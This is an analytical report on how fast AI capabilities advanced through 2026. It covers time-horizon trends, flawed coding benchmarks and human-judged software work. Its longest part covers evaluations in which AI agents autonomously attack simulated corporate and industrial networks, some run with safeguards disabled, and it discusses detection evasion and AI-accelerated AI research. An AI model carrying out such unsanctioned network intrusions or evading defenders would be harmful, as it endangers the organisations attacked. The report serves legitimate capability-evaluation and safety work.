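In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applied the time-horizon method to its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness. The tasks test skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and attacking web applications. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It reported the task length, in expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and allowed 2.5 million tokens per task in a simple scaffold.

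Under those conditions, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on security tasks like those in the suite that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the best models' horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024.

Revising the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. A 16-minute horizon would reach 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years, it would have grown 8-fold at the slower rate and 34-fold at the faster.

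Then AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both did substantially better than either rate predicted. Six tasks in the suite take an expert 8 to 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token cap.

This was much faster than the earlier pace. If the horizon had kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would have grown from 16 minutes at the release of Sonnet 4.5 to roughly 40 minutes by the release of Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line, but the line would have had to be twelve times higher for a model on it to reach even an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks.

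AISI nevertheless declined, reasonably, to say whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI had few human timings for them. A model that could do 80% of all eight-to-twelve-hour security tasks of this kind, and always failed the rest, would still pass six chosen at random about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 = 26%). Perfect scores on these six therefore cannot distinguish a model with an 80% horizon of about ten hours from one with a much longer horizon. The suite also lacked longer tasks that could show where the models begin to fail.

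The token cap lowers scores, but AISI keeps it so that it can compare old and new models, and because without it success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. In its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, forty times the cap, and expects that even more would help. It also found that recent models benefit most from having more tokens. The capped trend therefore probably understates how quickly the abilities available to a well-funded user have grown.

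AISI checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out one model at a time. The resulting doubling times ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, all well below eight. AISI also compared its estimate with METR's software data, from which it calculated an 80% doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

| Series | Success level | Doubling time in months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
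| METR, software, models since 2019 | 50% | 6.5 | 3.6 times |
| METR, software, models since 2023 | 50% | 4.3 | 6.9 times |
| METR, software, models since 2024 | 50% | 2.9 | 17 times |
| METR's software data as AISI analysed them, models since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 | 7.2 times |
| AISI, security, estimate of November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 | 2.8 times |
| AISI, security, estimate of February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 | 5.9 times |

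The estimates of 4.2 and 4.7 months are close, which is some evidence that the rapid pace is not specific to AISI's tasks. The evidence would be stronger if the two measurements were fully independent, but METR's suite includes security tasks and both organisations test many of the same models. The estimates in the table also depend on the analyst's choices, as METR's software data give either 2.9 or 4.2 months depending on the success level, the starting date and the models included.

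When AISI added Mythos Preview to its calculation for METR's software tasks, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4.0, whereas in security the same model was far above the trend line. Mythos Preview may have gained more in security than in general software work. But METR's tasks were already too easy to measure it properly, so a large gain in software could have gone unrecorded.

### A check across many tests

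Adding longer tasks is one way to deal with saturation, and combining tests is another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, notes that tests tend to saturate within one to three years, so its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them into one scale.

Like the reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian, the index uses item-response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are at the same time. In a simple version, a model with ability C gets the following score on a test with difficulty D:

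score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. In Epoch's data, GPT-5 mini at a medium reasoning setting scored 78% on a set of practice problems for a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test. Its ability was the same in both cases, so the gap comes from the tests. Once enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the method can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale, even if no single test could usefully measure both.

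The index's points have no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's horizons are measured in an expert's working time, which a reader can picture, while the index gives up that concrete meaning to combine more tests. Steady growth in points is compatible with exponential growth in hours, because METR's curve uses the logarithm of time. A straight line on the index therefore does not contradict METR's findings, and a trend break would appear as a bend in that line.

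In September 2026, an Epoch data insight reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, which was above the earlier trend. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two months before. At 14 points a year, the record would have risen by two to three points in that time, but it rose by five. On 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

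Two months is too short a period to establish a new rate from a five-point rise. A model far above the trend should also hold first place for a long time. The only model to have done so is GPT-4, which led the index for about a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Fable 5.2 was tied after eight days, which looks more like two companies moving quickly than one model leaping ahead of the field.

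The index averages over many subjects, so a jump confined to security could easily go unnoticed. High scores may also exaggerate how useful a model is. Hong found that neither of the two leading models met Epoch's standard for its employees when doing some of Epoch's real work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader objection of this kind. Forecasters have used the index to estimate horizons for models that METR had not measured, and one such estimate put the best 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours. Naam compared this with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research work. The estimate was 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which implies a figure of about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's. When Naam compared the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Some of the gap may come from extending METR's hours beyond the range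 METR considered reliable. But METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it, so the hours are unlikely to carry over unchanged.

### A jump or a steeper line

A one-off jump and a faster trend look the same when a model is first released. After a one-off jump, later models improve at the old rate and stay a constant distance above the old trend line, whereas after a lasting acceleration they move further and further above it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared within weeks of each other, so together they showed that security ability was higher than expected but gave almost no evidence about the new slope.

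Anthropic's own models provide a longer series. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

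The interval starts at 1.3, so some acceleration is likely, but its form is unclear. METR argued against a jump as the only explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic moved to its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. If that reading is right, part of the apparent doubling came from moving to a larger kind of model, which a company cannot do every few months.

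The evidence from timed tasks for a trend break is strongest in security, where two models from different companies far exceeded a trend that AISI had estimated only weeks before. The evidence is weaker for software. METR's horizons have grown quickly since 2023, but its reported November doubling time of 3.6 months is only a little shorter than the 4.3 months it had found in January, and the difference is smaller than the one METR produced by changing its tasks. The index suggests a faster general pace since late 2025 but doesn't show which fields sped up. To find out whether security has a new trend, AISI would need tasks that Mythos Preview fails and later models pass, with enough human timings to place them on the scale. In May it was building harder cyber ranges and adding active defenders, but it does not use its ranges to calculate time horizons.

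## Software work judged by maintainers and clients

Most coding benchmarks, including METR's older tasks, score the model's work automatically. But a code change can pass every automated test and still be hard to read, break something the tests don't cover, or leave the real problem unsolved. Maintainers and clients would reject such work, so several groups have tried to measure how often AI agents produce work they would accept.

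### How the standard coding tests wore out

For about two years, developers mostly compared coding models on SWE-bench Verified. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Each problem began as a report of a bug or missing feature that a programmer later resolved. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. Hidden tests then check that the change fixes the problem without breaking anything that worked before.

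OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty problems from an older collection. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

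Most of the flawed problems had tests that were too strict. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out. About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, were flawed. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score 84%, so slow progress around 80% was poor evidence that models had stopped improving.

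The audit also found contamination. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. For some problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description word for word. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that introduced the parameter the hidden tests required. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro.

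It later withdrew that recommendation too. On SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, at least ten percentage points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks are too lenient. For 9.4% of all tasks, human reviewers most often chose weak tests, which an incomplete fix can pass, as the main fault. Automatic scoring can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability, and the two errors need not cancel out.

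### Changes that pass the tests but not the review

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of automatic scores with maintainers' judgements. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the changes had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change (accept it into the project) without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

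Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their automatic scores, which METR had adjusted in the same way.

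Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem. Someone who saw only the automatic scores would have overestimated the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the study's problems, against 51 for 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's work. Many of the additional passes had poor code quality.

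It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Across all five models, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. When METR left out GPT-5, the only model that had not held the top score at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12. The true difference could therefore easily be zero, and METR considers the evidence for slower growth weak.

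The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after the maintainer comments on it. METR thought better instructions might fix many of the problems, and did not conclude that the models were incapable of producing work that could be merged. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to models from late 2026.

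### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells coding agents, built a test around the maintainer's decision. For the first version, released in June 2026, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. To do well, a change must be correct, include good tests, stay within the scope of the request and match the style of the surrounding code.

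Grading combines hidden tests with a rubric, a list of criteria that the project's maintainer writes for the task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the rubric in that version covers whether the new behaviour is correct, old behaviour still works, the program builds cleanly, and the change follows the project's conventions. An agent that fixed a bug but needlessly rewrote three other files could lose marks here even if it got full marks on SWE-bench Verified.

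This is closer to a real review than hidden tests alone, but a maintainer who writes criteria in advance may not foresee every fault that would be obvious in the finished change. Cognition also has a commercial interest in how buyers compare coding agents, though other companies' models have the top scores on its test.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In results Anthropic published in November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, almost 17 points higher than its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (32.4%). But Fable 5.2 was less than four points ahead of the next-best model in the comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 (45.5%). GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

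Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the original test in June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Cognition has revised the test twice since then, so the 29.3% and 49.1% scores come from different versions, and a longer trend is hard to establish.

### The Remote Labor Index

Clients judge a finished product and may never look at the code. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, created the Remote Labor Index to measure how much freelance work agents can deliver to a client's standard. According to The Decoder, it consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. Scale AI reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200.

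An agent attempts each project, and human evaluators at the Center for AI Safety compare the result with what the paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. Nearly finished projects don't count toward the rate. The evaluators also judge the work in place of the client, who might have cared about different things.

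United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* gives the first results, from October 2025, as 2.5% for Manus (the best agent), 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. The rates in the table rose about sixteenfold in just over a year.

| Agent or model | First result or model release | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
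| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The project counts are calculated from the percentages. The middle of the table comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which tested Fable 5 and two other new models with stronger scaffolds than before. The scaffolds may explain some of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8%, but probably not all of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reached only 8.3% and 6.3% in the same round.

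The last two rates come from Anthropic, which also reports 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 thus completed nearly twice as many projects as any other model in the comparison. With 240 projects, chance alone would typically move a rate of 41% by about six points either way, far less than the 20-point gap. Who graded the new runs is a bigger uncertainty, because Anthropic's results page does not name the graders and refers readers to the system card for its methods. Judging whether a logo or web page is as good as a professional's is partly a matter of opinion, so more lenient graders could raise the rate even if the work were no better.

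The index is also a poor measure of coding ability, because Scale AI's headline rate combines software development with other fields, including design, architecture and data analysis. A model could gain a lot on the index by improving at design work without getting better at coding.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Software work matters particularly to AI companies because much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments. If models take over enough of that work, each generation could help produce the next one sooner. By early November 2026, Anthropic had said it was close to its capability threshold for this but had not declared the threshold reached.

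The threshold concerns the pace of progress, so no coding score is enough to determine whether a model has crossed it. The July 2026 version has two conditions, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that AI's own work is the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

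In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from one of the leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. By November, Anthropic had stated in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

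METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's investigation, read its public findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Direct tests of research skill help little because Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

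Cotra also worked out how much AI would have to help for the threshold to be met. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If training power grows at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour:

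increase in labour needed = (increase in the pace of discovery)²

Labour would then have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to around ten because faster research uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, but acknowledges that the true number could be much higher or lower.

Two differences may help explain the apparent conflict between a tenfold gain and METR's finding in November that none of the AI-designed evaluations it had requested were useful. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, while Anthropic's researchers also use unreleased ones. Designing an evaluation also takes judgement about what is worth measuring, whereas a researcher may get most of the benefit from an agent that quickly builds and runs what they have already decided to try.

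### Whether coding broke its trend

AI had completed work of this kind before any of these results. Agents delivered six acceptable freelance projects in October 2025, and maintainers were accepting some AI changes well before that. It is still unclear whether the later gains are a break from the earlier trend.

Whether the latest gain on the Remote Labor Index looks like a qualitative step depends on the scale. If the automation rate had kept rising by as many points per month as it did between the first results and the release of Fable 5, it would have reached about 25% in November, far below Fable 5.2's 41.3%. But METR and Epoch AI fit their curves to the odds of success, and on that scale the rise looks much steadier. The odds rose from 1 to 39 in the first results to about 1 to 5 by June. If they had kept growing by the same factor each month, the automation rate in November would have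 been about 40%, close to the actual figure.

That agreement is partly luck. The line is based on two results obtained with different scaffolds, and it predicts 28% for September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Progress on the index seems to have come in bursts, with Fable 5 and then with Fable 5.2.

Skills other than coding probably contributed a lot to the second burst. Fable 5.2 was 20 points ahead of every other model on the index, but only 3.6 points ahead on FrontierCode 2.0 and 4.4 on FrontierSWE v2, another coding test in Anthropic's comparison. If better coding had doubled the number of finished projects, the lead on the coding tests would probably be bigger. Anthropic also describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D, hardware and motion design, which would help with freelance work in those fields.

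Fable 5 is the better candidate for a jump in coding itself. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that the model solved 65.5% of tasks on the first attempt on Mercor's software test. The next four models scored between 40.8% and 45.3%. Each score has a margin of error of about six points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Mercor had never recorded a larger one between consecutive frontier releases.

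Selected organisations had been using Mythos Preview, a model of the same class as the public release, since April. Public users therefore got several months of progress at once, and public scores would have jumped even if the company's unreleased models had been improving steadily. Evidence from graded work suggests that coding ability has risen very fast and somewhat unevenly, possibly with a one-off jump when the Mythos class arrived. That evidence does not establish a break in the trend, and the small leads on coding tests in November look more like several companies advancing together.

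## Simulated attacks on whole networks

An attempt on a cyber range succeeds if the agent controls the part of the network it had to take over by the end of the run, so scoring it doesn't require the kind of judgement a maintainer uses to decide whether a code change is good enough to keep. But ranges take months to build and each attempt can last for days, so testers have only a few ranges and usually give each model about ten attempts.

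### What a range adds to a puzzle

In a capture-the-flag task, the agent knows that the target has a weakness, and the target is usually a single program or machine. A range contains many machines, most of which may be of no use to an attacker. AISI describes its ranges as networks built by experts, with weaknesses arranged in a chain that begins where an intruder has just gained access. The agent has to work out which machines matter and use what it finds on one to make progress on another. It also has to keep track of what it has tried over many hours, and notice a failed plan while it has enough tokens to try another.

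An agent can be good at the separate steps of an attack and still fail to attack a whole network. According to AISI's April post on Claude Mythos Preview, the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Yet it finished AISI's first range in only 3 of 10 attempts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, shows a wider gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 94% on short network-attack exercises and 27% on scenarios that ran from beginning to end.

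### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI gives each agent up to 100 million tokens per attempt and counts the steps completed, so it can measure progress even in models that never finish.

Before April 2026, progress on simulated network attacks was gradual. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites figures that the NCSC published in March for a simulated attack on a company. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and the number of steps they completed rose nearly sixfold. A full attempt cost about £65. No model finished the attack, and the models did much worse in phases with little training data.

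| Model | Results published | Attempts completed | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading American closed models | July 2026 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

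The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and the July figures come from Woodward and Rogoyski.

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but three of its attempts completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. This pattern would make sense if a few hard steps were holding the agents back. If all 32 steps were equally difficult, the compounding formula would give an agent that averages 16 steps about a one-in-five chance of finishing each attempt. Opus 4.6 would then very probably have finished at least one of its ten attempts, but it finished none.

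If most attempts fail at the same few steps, a model that learns to handle those steps can go from never finishing the attack to finishing it often, without improving much at anything else. The average number of steps completed is then a weaker warning of such a jump than it seems, because several generations of models can get stuck at the same step.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

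A month later, as Shah reported, a newer checkpoint of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weaker evidence of improvement, because two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time even if the model's ability had not changed.

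The Decoder also reports that on The Last Ones, an older model such as GPT-4o soon stops advancing, however many tokens it has left, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber make rapid progress after the first million. A larger token budget therefore helps most when a model can already recover from its mistakes, and a score at any fixed budget may understate the gap between a capable model and a weak one.

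By July the range left little room to measure further improvement. The best closed models completed an average of 28.5 of its 32 steps in an assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### AgentCyberRange

AISI designs, runs and scores its own ranges, and outsiders cannot run them. In June 2026 a team at Fudan University in China published an open alternative, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026). It has eight simulated company networks with a total of 156 machines, of which 113 are decoys that play no part in the intended attack. A separate set of tasks covers 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications. The researchers tested six combinations of model and scaffold, and gave each three attempts.

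GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate on the network tasks, at 32%, about twice that of Claude Opus 4.7, which came second with 15%. The other four models, all Chinese, scored between 6% and 13%. On the web tasks, which involve attacking a single application, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were almost level at 16% and 15%. The network comparison is imperfect because the researchers excluded 12 Opus 4.7 trials in which the model refused to continue. Still, the results fit AISI's view that GPT-5.5 had made an unusually large jump in long attacks, and they come from different researchers using different networks.

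Agents spent much of their effort on machines that had no exploitable weakness. After taking over a machine, they often didn't search it for information that would have helped with the next one. A capture-the-flag task would hardly reveal these planning failures.

Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with hints. Specific information about the weaknesses in each network raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 32% to 46%. The agent still failed more than half of the tasks, so finding the weaknesses was only part of the difficulty.

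Results also varied widely between attempts and between networks. GPT-5.5 solved 44% of the network tasks in at least one of its three attempts, compared with 32% in an average attempt. The best agents took over nearly all of some networks but never got beyond the first machine in others.

Unlike AISI's first two ranges, some of the networks had antivirus software, traps for intruders and, in a few cases, an AI agent that watched for suspicious activity and responded to it. The attacking agents sometimes adapted when antivirus software blocked them. But they also kept setting off the traps and triggering warnings in the logs, so a real security team might well have caught them.

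The low scores do not contradict AISI's results, because AgentCyberRange stops each attempt after two hours or 500 steps, and the researchers tested neither Mythos Preview nor any model released after June. The study shows that in spring 2026 even one of the strongest public models was far from reliable at attacking a variety of networks.

### Zero Energy

AISI responded to the spring results by building harder ranges. It spent five months designing, building and securing the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped to build it and that the NCSC helped to review its security architecture. Before AISI used the range, experts considered how an attacker might approach the network and reviewed the design for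 weaknesses. The network follows many standard defensive practices, including automated protection on its machines.

AISI had built a weak route into each of its earlier ranges for the models to find. It built none into Zero Energy, so a model had to find a way through that the designers had not intended and their reviewers had missed. AISI told the models to take control of the research part of the network but not how to do it, and gave them no login credentials or internet access.

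AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, less than AISI had allowed for The Last Ones.

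The title of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI had needed to build the network. Thesis9 points out that this compares breaking into a network with building one, and doesn't show how long human attackers would have taken.

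AISI had expected the range to last longer as a test. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the new tests at the first attempt. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference.

AISI was also struck by behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models at the Critical level in cybersecurity, because one criterion for that level is devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

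### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off and used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the success rates do not apply to the released products.

A mistake in setting up the network also gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, roughly what an intruder with a foothold would have. The result is therefore good evidence that the Astra models can get from a foothold to a protected part of a network, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. All three models had the same advantage, so the mistake does not explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol failed. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version of the range.

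No security team was watching the network, either, and neither people nor AI systems responded to alarms. This is probably the most important limit on what the result means for a well-defended company. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given defenders plenty of time to notice the intruder and cut it off. In Irregular's exercises in evading detection, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51% and GPT-6 Astra averaged 52%. On exercises in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the average rose from 85% to 100%. If those exercises are a fair guide, GPT-6 Astra had improved much more at getting through defences than at staying unnoticed.

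The network was also smaller than a real company's, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. That gave an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked the software updates released since September. Both probably made the attack easier.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve on them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may be the more common use.

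### How far open-weight models trail

A developer can monitor and restrict a closed model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. AISI therefore estimates how long open-weight models take to match the cyber abilities of the best closed ones. In July 2026 it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

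How far open-weight models lag depends on the test. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports a lag of about seven months on The Last Ones, where the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.5. AISI had not tuned its setup for the open models, so its results may slightly underestimate them.

Open models were also cheaper to run. An attempt using the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who needs only one success could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the low price matters less if the model always fails.

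Later that month the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, which had come out a little over five months earlier. Woodward and Rogoyski concluded that the ability to carry out a complete attack on a weakly defended network was no longer limited to a few closed models.

AISI warned in July that its estimate did not show whether open models would also catch up with the latest jumps, those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It got a partial answer in December from Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its parameters in November, a lag of four or five months.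 AISI considers the gap broadly unchanged.

On a range called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 did so in 2, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version of that range. Neither model completed the third range, Zero Energy.

These figures are consistent with equal ability but do not establish it. Ten attempts are too few to tell a model that succeeds 15% of the time from one that succeeds 40% of the time. On Zero Energy, two models that both fail every time could still differ widely in ability.

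The test conditions made the result more worrying for an open model than for a closed one. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same agent setup without internet access, but that AISI had to disable the safeguards on Mythos 5, while it ran Kimi as released. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so anyone who downloads it gets the ability that AISI tested. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

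If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra's performance on Zero Energy between January and April 2027. This is a simple extrapolation, and AISI's July warning applies to it even more strongly because no open-weight model has yet solved the range, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run.

### From no solves to all solves

The Zero Energy result was a first completion. It could not strictly be a trend break, because a new range has no earlier scores to form a trend. OpenAI's models went from no solves to solving every completed run in about two months, between the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and that change needs explaining.

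Part of the explanation is that AISI reported each run of the test only as a success or a failure. On The Last Ones, AISI could count steps along a known route, but a test without a planted route has no ready-made list of steps to count.

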